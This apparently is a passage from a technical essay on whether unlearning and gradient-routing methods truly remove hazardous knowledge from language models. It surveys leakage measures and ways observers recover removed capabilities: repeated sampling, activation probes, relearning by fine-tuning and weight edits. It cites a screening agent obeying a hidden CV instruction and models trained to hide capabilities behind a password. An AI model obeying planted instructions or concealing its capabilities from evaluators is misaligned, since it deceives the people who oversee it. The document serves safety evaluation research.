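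*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures what remains after unlearning as mutual information with the forgotten data. Mutual information is also a Shannon measure, so a low value wouldn't by itself rule out that an attacker can recover a few facts completely.

A model could have a high average loss on biology because it predicts a few tokens extremely badly, while still predicting most tokens well. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss on every token of the biology test set for SGTM, the two filtered models, and the unfiltered model. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the other models and no large group of extreme ones, so its high average reflects worse predictions across many tokens.

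This rules out the problem it was meant to address, but not the one in the virology example, where a small share of dangerous answers remains easy. Every model predicts some tokens well, because biology articles are full of words like "the". A plot of all the losses doesn't show which of the easy tokens matter.

Roland and colleagues instead measured how much each token's loss rose when the relevant module was off, using one sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. In a sentence about dormant herpes infections, the loss rose sharply on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", and hardly changed on ordinary words. This suggests that removing a module affects the vocabulary of its field, although they chose the sentences to illustrate the effect.

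The same pattern appeared with MaxEnt, the unlearning method whose effect mostly disappeared after brief retraining. High losses on the right words therefore don't show whether a capability was removed or suppressed.

### Planting a secret

Virology is hard to treat as a secret because nobody can list everything it includes or say how much an attacker already knows. A developer can get a well-defined channel by inventing a fact. For example:

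1. Make a list of 1,024 invented names for the receptor of an invented virus.
2. Choose one at random and put it in the forget data.
3. Train the model and ablate θ_F.
4. Let an attacker who knows the list, but not the choice, examine the ablated model and guess the name.

Without the model, the attacker has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. If the attacker succeeds 1 time in 16 over many repetitions, the leakage is

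log₂((1/16) ÷ (1/1,024)) = log₂ 64 = 6 bits

At the maximum of 10 bits, the attacker would always succeed. Because the name is random, a filtered model can't help anyone guess it, so there is no need to train one for comparison.

A real attacker might miss something in the weights, so this result is a lower limit on the leakage. If the attacker always makes the best possible guess, 6 bits is also the capacity, because all the names were equally likely. The ablated model could then multiply the expected gain by at most 64 for any attacker whose gain depends only on the name and is never negative.

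Different kinds of leak can have the same min-entropy leakage. If every ablated model narrows the choice from 1,024 names to 16, both min-entropy and Shannon leakage are 6 bits. If one training run in 16 produces a model that reveals the name and the others reveal nothing, min-entropy leakage is still about 6 bits, but Shannon leakage is only about 0.6.

The second case is also a reason to be careful with averages over training runs, because a developer releases one particular model. Alvim and colleagues discuss a more pessimistic measure that uses the worst observation instead of the average. It gives the full 10 bits here, because the worst model leaks everything.

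Leakage can also build up over many answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proves that if a change shifts the model's score for every token by at most c, the old and new output distributions diverge by at most c²/2. If planting a name shifts each score by at most 0.1 relative to a model without it, each output token can leak at most 0.005 in natural-log units, or about 0.007 bits. Over 1,000 tokens, the limit rises to about 7 bits, which is most of the name. The paper's corresponding result for hidden activations is a lower limit on leakage, so activations may reveal a secret that the answers barely show.

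A planted name tests only whether θ_R stores an arbitrary fact. The result is weak evidence about skills, which a model may learn from many examples without memorizing any of them.

### Using a test score as the gain

Gain functions can measure skills as well as facts. The secret x could be the answer key to a virology test, the action w a set of answers, and g(w, x) the share that are correct. We then compare an attacker who has the ablated model with the same attacker who has the filtered model. In the earlier example, the filtered model scored 40% and the ablated model 55%. The extra leakage is 15 percentage points as a difference, or log₂(55/40) ≈ 0.46 bits as a log ratio.

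Subtraction and division can rank leaks differently. Raising the chance of success from 1/1,024 to 1/16 is a leak of 6 bits but only about 6 percentage points, while raising it from 1/2 to 1 is a leak of 1 bit but 50 points. Subtraction seems more appropriate for estimating the expected number of successful attacks, and division is useful for comparing a result with capacity.

The choice of gain can matter even more. Suppose a protocol has ten steps, and a model gets each step right independently with a probability of 0.5 if filtered and 0.9 if ablated:

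| What counts as a gain | Filtered | Ablated | Extra leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 bits |
| All ten steps are right | 0.001 | 0.35 | 8.5 bits |

The models are the same in both rows. The first row is more relevant if the attacker can find and correct mistakes, and the second if one wrong step ruins the experiment. Only someone who knows the subject can judge which case is more realistic.

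Leakage also depends on the number of attempts. *Leak@k* (2025) scores the most revealing of k sampled answers to each question. If a model reveals a fact in 1% of its answers, an attacker who samples 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. The attacker would still have to recognize the correct answer, so the score may overstate the danger when wrong answers are plausible.

A measure based on a pass mark can fall when an attacker learns more, wrongly suggesting that the secret is safer. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a measure that equals 1 if the attacker's best guess has at least a certain probability of being right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cutoff is two thirds and the attacker is initially 70% sure of a secret bit, so the measure is 1. An observation then leaves the attacker either 90% or 50% sure, with equal probability, so the average of the measure falls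 to 0.5. Developers can avoid this by applying the pass mark to each attempt, for instance by counting a gain of 1 whenever an attempt produces a working protocol.

### SGTM's leakage in equivalent tokens

Shilov and colleagues use the word "leakage" for something different. They ask how much forget data an ordinary model would need to perform as well on the forget data as the ablated SGTM model. The definition is

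Leakage = N_ordinary / N_unlabeled

Here N_unlabeled is the amount of unlabeled forget data in the SGTM run, and N_ordinary is the amount of forget data in an ordinary training run that uses the same retain data and ends with the same forget loss. N_ordinary is estimated by training ordinary models with increasing amounts of Spanish forget data and interpolating between the two closest losses.

In the main example, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. The ablated model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Data filtering always has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because the filtered model trains on whatever the filter misses.

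For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. It was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign for larger models. But the larger models they tested also trained for longer. The 64-million-parameter model took about eight times as many steps as the smallest. If leakage falls by half while the unlabeled text grows eightfold, the model still gains the equivalent of four times as many forget tokens. For a dangerous subject, the total amount learned may matter more than the leakage percentage.

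The measure has other weaknesses. To make models of different sizes easier to compare, Shilov and colleagues left out their adjustment for very improbable Spanish words, which could make leakage look lower than it is. The formula also divides by the unlabeled Spanish data alone. The other 574 million Spanish tokens were labeled but still updated the embeddings, which remain after ablation. If every Spanish story had a label, the denominator would be zero and the leakage undefined, even though some Spanish data could still have influenced the retained parameters.

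Two models with the same loss may have learned different things. An ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish presumably learns common words first, but an SGTM model with the same loss might have learned different words. The token count doesn't limit the chance that the SGTM model has learned any particular word, so although it is useful for comparing training methods, it isn't a security guarantee.

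### GRAM's compute ratio

Roland and colleagues convert loss into training compute instead. During the training of an ordinary model on all the data, they measure its loss on each subject about 100 times. They then fit a curve that gives the loss after s steps:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the ordinary model would need to reach any given loss. The compute ratio is the number of steps for the tested model's loss divided by the number for the fully trained ordinary model's loss.

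For example, suppose A is 10, α is 0.1, s₀ is 0 and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 3.98. If an ablated model has a loss of 4.27, the curve gives about 5,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.5. The ablated model's loss is only 7% higher, but reducing the loss from 4.27 to 3.98 took the ordinary model half of its training. Compute ratios are therefore easier to compare across subjects and model sizes than differences in loss. SGTM's compute penalty is 1 minus this ratio, so a penalty of 38% corresponds to a ratio of 0.62.

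Roland and colleagues describe a ratio of 0 on removed subjects as ideal, but for containment the target is the filtered model's ratio.

The ratio doesn't bound how much work an attacker would need to restore the capability. On children's stories, the 75 steps of retraining raised the filtered models' ratio from 0.78 to 0.87 because the models already knew English, so a ratio of 0.78 doesn't mean that 22% of the training was missing.

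A model's loss doesn't put a limit on the chance of a successful attack. An ordinary model stopped halfway through training may know a little of everything, while an ablated model with the same loss may write excellent English and know almost no virology. Roland and colleagues note that loss strongly predicts performance on practical tasks but may be an incomplete measure. Shilov and colleagues say, more cautiously, that loss may not show conclusively that a dangerous capability is gone. Their models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of such capabilities.

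### Measuring flow from a prompt

None of these measures of trained models comes with a proof that a low number limits what an attacker can learn. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a method for protecting AI agents, which estimates how much information flows from one part of a prompt to a language model's output. Any word in a prompt might slightly affect any word of the answer, so a system that only labels data as secret or untrusted soon gives almost everything one of those labels.

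GIF stands for geometric information flow. To calculate it, one chooses a part of the prompt and imagines adding a little random noise, with variance τ, to its embeddings. The flow is the mutual information between the noise and the next token. Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that responds to small changes in nearly the same way:

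GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλ_i)

Each λ_i measures how strongly the output probabilities respond when the noise pushes the embeddings in a particular direction. A direction with no effect has λ_i = 0 and adds nothing to the sum.

They prove that the true flow is at most GIF plus an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks, and they checked the proof in Lean. The guarantee covers only small changes to the embeddings of one prompt, not replacing a sentence with a completely different one. The number of bits also depends on τ. If one direction has a λ of 300 and the others have no effect, GIF is 1 bit when τ is 0.01 and 2 bits when τ is 0.05.

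In one example, an agent screening job applicants reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and obeys it. Of the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the rest of the prompt.

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on three sets of agent tasks involving malicious instructions or private data. For each action, they ranked the prompt's tokens by flow and measured what share of the top tokens came from the malicious or private text. They used this share to identify runs that broke the security policy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GIF scored 0.80 using the top five tokens and 0.91 using the top 50. GPT-5.5, prompted to pick out the influential tokens, scored 0.73 and 0.87 and cost about nine times as much.

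These tests used the rankings because the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable. The results are good evidence that GIF finds the influential parts of a prompt, but weaker evidence that "82 bits" is meaningful as a quantity.

The same method might also measure the flow from forget data into retained parameters, though nobody appears to have tried it. This would involve adding noise to the forget data instead of the prompt and calculating how θ_R responds at the end of training. The calculation is easy for the two-parameter network. If the right answer is y for the labeled forget example and still 1 for its unlabeled counterpart, then r ends at 0.1 − 0.01y, so raising y by 1 lowers r by 0.01.

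Measuring this leakage in bits is a problem because an attacker who reads r as exactly 0.091 can work out that y was 0.9, and with unlimited precision the mutual information is infinite. GIF avoids this problem because the model chooses its next token at random, which hides small changes. Published weights have no such randomness, so a developer would have to add noise to them or rely on the randomness of training. If y varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to r, the flow is ½ log₂(1 + 1), or half a bit.

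The calculation would be much harder for a real network because it would have to follow the effect of each forget example through every later training step, and training SGTM's 64-million-parameter model took 33,120 steps. A local guarantee would also cover only small changes to the forget data, whereas containment depends on what happens when all of it is removed.

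## What different observers can recover

An ablated model may reveal nothing to one observer and a great deal to another. A developer who claims containment therefore has to specify the observer. Five kinds matter most:

| Observer | What they can use |
|---|---|
| Prompt sender | The model's answers to any question |
| Informed prompt sender | The same answers, plus documents that supply what the model doesn't know |
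| Activation reader | The numbers inside the network while it answers |
| Weight holder | Every parameter |
| Trainer | Further training on data of their own |

Someone with the weights and enough computing power can do everything in the table. The observers aren't perfectly ordered, though. A customer of a fine-tuning service can train a model without seeing its weights, and an informed prompt sender knows more than an ordinary one but has the same access.

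In the switch network, a gate set to 0 hides a table of answers that remains in θ_R. Moving the gate changes who can find the table:

| Position of the gate | Prompt sender | Activation reader | Trainer | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the table | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Before the table | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| One gate on each side | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

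If the gate comes after the table, the network still looks up every answer before multiplying it by 0, so the answer appears in the activations. If the gate comes before the table, the table receives no input and produces no output, but training still opens the gate because raising it would lower the loss. With a gate on each side, raising one has no effect while the other is 0, so both gates and the table have gradients of zero and ordinary training never changes them. Someone who can read the weights can still set both gates to 1.

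No developer would build the third network on purpose, but a developer who tested it by retraining would wrongly conclude that the table was gone.

### Sending prompts

A prompt sender can ask the same question many times. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports a test of this on TOFU, a benchmark in which models have to forget facts about invented authors. The score reflects how often an answer implies the correct one:

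| Model | One answer | Best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 |
| After NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 |
| After RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 |
| After PARS (the paper's own method) | 13.0 | 73.7 |

All three methods reduced what the model revealed in a single answer. With 64 attempts, the RMU model revealed more than the original, and the other two methods achieved only modest reductions. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained without the invented authors, so some of the correct answers could be due to chance.

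An observer can also change the question slightly. *The Unseen Threat* tested this on image classifiers that were supposed to forget half the images in one class. The researchers added a little random noise to each forgotten image, made 100 versions, and counted how many the unlearned classifier still recognized. They then did the same with a classifier retrained without those images. Residual knowledge is the ratio

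r = P(unlearned model is right) ÷ P(retrained model is right)

If the unlearned model recognizes 90 of the 100 versions and the retrained model recognizes 75, r is 1.2. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge at a noise level of about 0.03.

Ordinary tests can miss this. On a smaller set of images, an unlearning method called NTK differed from the retrained model by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four standard measures, but its ratio stayed above 1. Two other methods had ratios below 1 on CIFAR-10 even without noise, because they had damaged the model. The resulting models misclassified 61% and 66% of the forgotten images, compared with 9% for the retrained model.

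Some of the excess may be ordinary variation between training runs. The paper compares the retrained model only with itself, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. A second retrained model would have shown how much two models differ when neither has seen the images.

The paper also proves that models can satisfy the (ε, δ) inequalities of certified unlearning and still disagree near some inputs. The result is weak for good certificates. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, it guarantees disagreement with probability at most about 0.5%.

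### Supplying the missing knowledge

Removing facts from a model doesn't stop an attacker from pasting them into the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use dangerous information supplied this way, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM, though they did not test it. They see removal as one layer of defense among several.

This weakness doesn't violate containment, because the filtered model has it too. But it does affect the absence condition, which requires the filtered model to lack the capability. Suppose a filtered model scores 40% on a virology test by itself and 75% with three relevant papers in its prompt. If attackers can get the papers, the absence condition should be judged by the 75% score.

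Supplying the papers also makes the comparison more sensitive to skills. If the ablated model scores 40% without the papers and 85% with them, it probably retains some virology skill that the filtered model lacks. A test without the papers would have shown no difference between the two models.

### Reading activations

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves two limits that explain how a model can hide a secret from prompt senders while leaving it in the activations. A language model's last step converts its final hidden activations into a score for each token. Suppose the activations carry a secret along some direction v. Let μ be the average position along v for a given value of the secret, and τ² the variance of unrelated noise along v. Let ε be the most that a step of length 1 along v changes any token's score, ignoring a change that is equal for all tokens, since that doesn't affect their probabilities.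 Then

information about the secret in the activations ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

information about the secret in the next token ≤ ε² Var(μ)

The entropy power of μ, N(μ), equals its variance if μ has a normal distribution. If that variance is 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the activations carry at least 1.66 bits about the secret, while the next token carries at most 0.0013 bits. An unlearning method can reduce ε by changing only the last step, which leaves the activations unchanged.

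The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent of the secret, and that the secret varies continuously. If the secret is a name from a finite list, N(μ) is 0 and so is the lower limit, so the experiments are more informative about individual facts.

In these experiments, the researchers trained a new last step, called a probe, for each layer of an unlearned model, using 80% of the questions about the forgotten material. They tested whether the probe could answer the remaining 20% from that layer's activations. One question was when the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the correct answer was 2005. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probes for layer 28 recovered 2005 from all three.

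They found similar gaps across TOFU, news articles and hazardous biology. But the probes were trained on part of the forget data, and in TOFU that data was 400 questions about only 20 authors. A probe might learn an author's genre from one question and use it to guess the answer to another. Applying the same probes to a model that had never seen the forget data would have distinguished such guesses from hidden knowledge.

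*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, from January 2026, does include such a model. Two probes are trained to detect whether a piece of text belonged to the forget data. One reads the original model's final hidden layer, the other reads the unlearned model's, and training also pushes them to agree. The information they share is the residual knowledge, which can't exceed 1 bit because the answer is yes or no. For example, the probes gave a question about one invented author's writing style a 92% chance of belonging to the forget data before unlearning and 85% afterwards. For a question about another author's popular book, the figure fell from 95% to 17%.

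| Llama 8B after | Residual knowledge, in bits |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget data | 0.002 |

The near-zero figure for retraining is good evidence that the probes detect traces of training and not just the topic of the text. Across three model families, residual knowledge also correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test. But recognizing a text is different from being able to answer questions about it, so these figures don't measure a capability.

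RMU looks best in this table, but its ranking depends on the observer:

| Test | RMU's result | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 31.2% | SimNPO 41.6%, NPO 42.5% |
| Membership probes, Llama 8B | 0.08 bits | 0.14 to 0.41 bits |
| Best of 64 answers on TOFU | 96.7 | 73.7 to 80.5 |
| Training steps to relearn biology | 50 | 325 to 350 for filtering and SGTM |

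Lower is better in the first three rows, and higher is better in the last. The tests use different models and data, so the table can't show exactly how much the observer matters. But on hazardous biology, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* found that RMU had the best multiple-choice score of the three methods but was much more vulnerable than the other two to probes that write out full answers. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few options, so an unlearning method can score well just by disrupting that ranking.

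More access doesn't help if the observer uses it badly. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide capabilities unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring them out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, and giving the model a few examples or the start of an answer worked fairly well. Adjusting the activations directly was ineffective, although it requires more access than prompting does.

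### Training the model further

Relearning tests are where localization looks strongest. Shilov and colleagues trained every parameter of their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until each model's biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model:

| Model | Steps needed | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
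| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The filtered models relearn biology too, because training on biology teaches it to any working model. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and restoring a filtered model took roughly two thirds of that amount. Restoring the RMU model took about a tenth, which suggests that most of its knowledge was still there.

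Containment therefore requires the ablated model to relearn no faster than the filtered one. No useful model could meet a target of never relearning. Slower relearning isn't always better, because a damaged model learns everything slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by retraining filtered models that they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. In the later stages, SGTM relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model, so its 25-step lead in the table may just reflect its weaker general performance.

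The children's-story experiment has a clearer case of damage. The DEMix model had learned very little about any kind of story, and its compute ratio on general stories was only 0.25. After brief retraining on the removed topics, its ratio there rose only from 0.26 to 0.30, while the filtered models reached 0.87. Because DEMix also did badly on general stories, this difference does not show that it is more secure.

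Roland and colleagues also used these stories to measure what happens when forget data can update the core directly. When they raised p_as from 0 to 1, the ratio on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89 before retraining and from 0.78 to 0.97 after. Retraining added 0.09 at p_as = 0 and 0.08 at p_as = 1, about the same as for the filtered models, so in this case the leak was already visible before retraining.

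The researchers retrained the 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, or 1.3% of the original text on it, for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM again resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than the unlearning method MaxEnt. This test represents an attacker with little data, and the researchers expect even filtered models to recover partly if an attacker has much more.

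The scaling experiment used the same half a million tokens for every model size. Larger models recovered less, but their original training sets were also larger, so the attack was relatively weaker. Part of the apparent gain in security therefore comes from the design of the test.

*Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study of filtering, used a much larger attack of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Its filtered models resisted the attack far better than models whose safeguards were added after training.

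Relearning can distinguish methods that score similarly on other tests. In *The Unseen Threat*, two methods called NegGrad+ and RURK both came within 2.7 points of the retrained model on average across the standard measures. The retrained model, which was trained without the forgotten images, needed about 17 passes through them to learn them. NegGrad+ needed one pass, so it had probably kept most of the information about them. RURK had not relearned them after 30 passes, so it resisted relearning more than the model trained without them. The extra resistance presumably comes from RURK's training, which deliberately makes the model fail on noisy versions of those images.

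Relearning results are hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles and measured how closely the models could then reproduce the articles. A SimNPO model's score rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The original model had scored 56.3 before unlearning, so the 75 steps must have taught the SimNPO model some of the text as well as uncovering what it had retained.

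PARS trains a model to defeat probes at several layers. With relearning, its score rose only from 0.9 to 26.8, while the best earlier method reached 39.5. This suggests that removing information from activations can also make relearning harder, but on TOFU, PARS did no better than NPO after relearning.

### Information and ability

The number 3,233 is the product of the primes 53 and 61. No other primes multiply to 3,233, so anyone who knows the number has, in Shannon's sense, complete information about its factors. Factoring 3,233 is easy, but RSA encryption relies on attackers being unable to factor numbers with hundreds of digits. If a model output the factors of such a number to an attacker who already knew the number, the mutual information and min-entropy leakage would both be zero, but the attacker could read messages that had been unreadable before.

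Dangerous knowledge could work the same way. Published papers might together determine how to carry out a procedure, even though an expert would need years to work it out from them. A model that worked it out in a minute would add no information beyond what the papers contain, but it would give an attacker a new ability.

Training noninterference still detects the factors if they came from the forget data, because removing those data changes θ_R. It can't detect factors that the model computes itself or learns from retain data. The absence condition has to cover those cases, and it should be defined by what a realistic attacker could do with the filtered model, rather than by what an attacker with unlimited computing power could have deduced without it.

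Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. Each method f gives a probability for the secret y, with or without seeing an observation x:

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y) that any f in V achieves without x

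H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y) that any f in V achieves with x

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

I_V is the usable information. If V contains every possible method, it equals mutual information.

For example, an observer sees two fair random bits, and the secret is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A linear probe weighs each bit separately, so it can do no better than guess, and the usable information is 0. A probe that can compare the bits always gets the secret right, and the usable information is 1 bit. Adding a third number that records whether the bits differ lets the linear probe recover the full bit too.

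Computation can create usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues' paper uses decryption as an example. A program that analyzes ordinary language can learn almost nothing from encrypted text but a lot from the same text after decryption.

This helps explain why different probes can disagree about the same model. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, activations that store something in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information but little that is usable. If observers in one V fail to extract a secret, observers outside that V might still succeed. Independence is a much stronger condition, because if the observation is independent of the secret, the usable information is zero for every V.

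An advantage of usable information is that researchers can estimate it from samples with a known margin of error, provided V isn't too complex. Quadrupling the number of samples typically halves the margin. Researchers can also calculate usable information for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes. If seeing the model's answer raises the probability an attacker gives to the right protocol step from 1/4 to 1/2, the gain is 1 bit. If the probability instead falls to 1/8, the gain is −1 bit. Looking at single cases can reveal a few dangerous answers that an average would hide.

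For containment, the most relevant quantity is the usable information in the ablated model beyond what the filtered model already provides. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* includes a conditional measure of this type, although it wasn't designed for containment. Suppose an attacker's predictions of the correct virology answers have an average loss of 1.5 bits with the filtered model alone and 1.1 bits with both models. The ablated model then gives that attacker 0.4 bits of extra usable information.

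### The cost of bringing out a capability

A trainer can either elicit a capability that the model already has or teach it a new one. Only the first would show that ablation had not removed the capability. One way to distinguish them is to limit how much training can change the model.

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The relationship followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. It held across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

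If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters can store 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two lines of text. Nobody could teach a model virology in that space, so a large improvement from so few parameters must draw on something the model already had. Ten thousand parameters can store 20,000 bytes, or several pages. That is enough for a short protocol, so the 95% figure is less conclusive.

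A developer could train the same numbers of parameters in the ablated model and the filtered model and compare how performance improves as more are trained. If the ablated model needed fewer trained parameters to improve, it would probably have kept some of the capability. In the switch network, changing a single parameter restores the whole capability. The developer still needs the filtered model as a baseline because it may have related skills that a little training can bring out.

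*Bits That Count* instead measures the amount of generalizable information, in bits, that a model learns during training, which it calls excess description length. When training elicits a capability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of the model's best performance, but the pattern is different when training teaches a capability.

Both measures depend on the training method. If a method recovers the capability with little training, that is good evidence that the capability was already there. If it needs a lot of training, the method may have failed to find the capability, as ordinary training fails to open the two gates.

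### Which definition protects against whom

A condition protects against an observer if the observer can get no more of the capability from the ablated model than from the filtered model. By this standard, the versions of noninterference differ a great deal:

| Condition | Observers it protects against |
|---|---|
| Module noninterference | None |
| Input noninterference | None |
| Equal outputs for every input | Both kinds of prompt sender |
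| Equal outputs and activations for every input | Prompt senders and activation readers |
| Equal distribution of θ_R | All five, if they don't know the random seed |
| Equal θ_R for every seed | All five, even if they know the seed |

Neither module nor input noninterference restricts what θ_R learned from the forget data.

The network's outputs must equal the filtered model's on every input, including noisy images and prompts that contain whole papers, not just on a test set. The network with a gate before its table shows why equal activations don't protect against someone who can train the network or has its weights.

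Approximate noninterference also covers all five observers but only limits their advantage. A limit on usable information protects only against observers whose methods belong to V, so a better attack that uses a method outside V can defeat it.

The right condition therefore depends on how a company releases its model. Equal outputs may be enough if the public can only send prompts, but not if the company offers fine-tuning, publishes the weights or has them stolen. If a thief also gets θ_F, none of these conditions helps, because the thief has the full model.

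## Whether containment can be verified

Tests on a trained model can show that containment has failed, for instance if the model answers virology questions far better than a filtered model does. They can't establish training noninterference, because that also depends on what training would have produced from other forget data.

### One run is not enough

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states the system goes through in one run. Some rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", apply to each trace separately, so the record of a run is enough to tell whether that run broke the rule. Noninterference can't be checked from the record of one run, because whether that run is acceptable depends on what happens in another.

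A rule about individual runs is a trace property, and a rule about the whole set of possible runs is a hyperproperty. Formally, a trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, one set for each system that complies. For example, the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second is a hyperproperty, and a single slow run doesn't necessarily violate it.

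In training, a trace is the whole history of the weights. Suppose one training procedure always sets a retained weight r to 0, and another sets r to 1 if the forget data contain a certain fact and to 0 otherwise. If the forget data lack the fact, both procedures produce the same history, although only the first satisfies noninterference. Even with a complete log of that run, an auditor couldn't tell which procedure the developer used.

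Two runs can disprove noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k partial runs are always enough to show a violation. With matched seeds, training noninterference is 2-safety, because any violation consists of two runs with the same retain data and seed but different values of θ_R. Proving noninterference this way would require comparing runs for every pair of forget sets. If each of 1,000 documents can be included or left out, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forget sets.

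The version that only requires equal distributions is more fragile. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer then makes the system always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret, even though every remaining run was already possible.

Fixing a random seed can do the same to training. In the earlier coin-flip example, the retained weight has the same distribution with and without the forget data, but if the developer always uses seed 0, the weight reveals whether the forget data were present. Requiring equality for every seed avoids this weakness, because removing some possible runs can't create a mismatch between the others.

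### Checking two copies at once

Self-composition turns noninterference from a claim about two runs into a claim about one. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk developed it for programs in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004). The method combines a program with a copy of itself, in which every variable is renamed, and runs the two as a single program. Noninterference then requires that if low = low′ at the start, low = low′ at the end, where low′ is the renamed copy of low.

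For the program low := high, the combined program is

low := high; low′ := high′

If low and low′ both start at 0, while high starts at 3 and high′ at 7, then low ends at 3 and low′ at 7, so the program violates noninterference.

Clarkson and Schneider prove the general result that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. An older proof technique then applies, which is to find a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For training noninterference, the natural statement is that both copies have the same θ_R.

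### The difficulty of checking a finished network

Wurm uses two linked copies of a finished network to check it for input noninterference. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly search for a violation. But two copies of a 50-unit network have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

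Wurm proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is in co-NP because a computer can quickly check a short certificate of any violation. It is complete because it is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Suppose a formula has two clauses, "a or b" and "not a". A ReLU network can compute M, the number of clauses that are true, and output ReLU(M − 1). If a is false and b is true, M is 2 and the output is 1. Otherwise, M is 1 and the output is 0.

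If every input is secret, noninterference requires a constant output. This network fails because some choice of a and b makes both clauses true. If no choice made both true, the output would always be 0 and the network would pass. A fast test for noninterference would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula can be true.

The same construction shows that checking whether two networks are equivalent is co-NP-complete, since one can compare the formula's network with a network that always outputs 0. The two linked copies also turn any noninterference question into an equivalence question, so a tool that checks equivalence can check noninterference. These are worst-case results, and some networks are easy to check. For example, a network with no connection from its secret inputs passes.

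The problem gets harder when the weights can vary, because the output then depends on products of unknowns. Two linear layers with fixed weights of 2 and 3 turn x into 6x, but if the weights are unknown, the output is w₁w₂x, and deeper networks produce longer products. An attacker who has the weights might ask whether changing each one by at most 0.01 could produce a forbidden output. Wurm studies this question for hardware faults.

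Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is this hard even for networks without activation functions, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed, and allowing only tiny changes to the weights doesn't make it easier. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places in the network, and whether the problem is as hard without this sharing is an open question.

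Even a successful check would cover only small changes. In the switch network, moving the gate from 0 to 0.01 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to only about 0.26, but setting the gate to 1 raises it to 0.993.

### Is exact noninterference the wrong specification?

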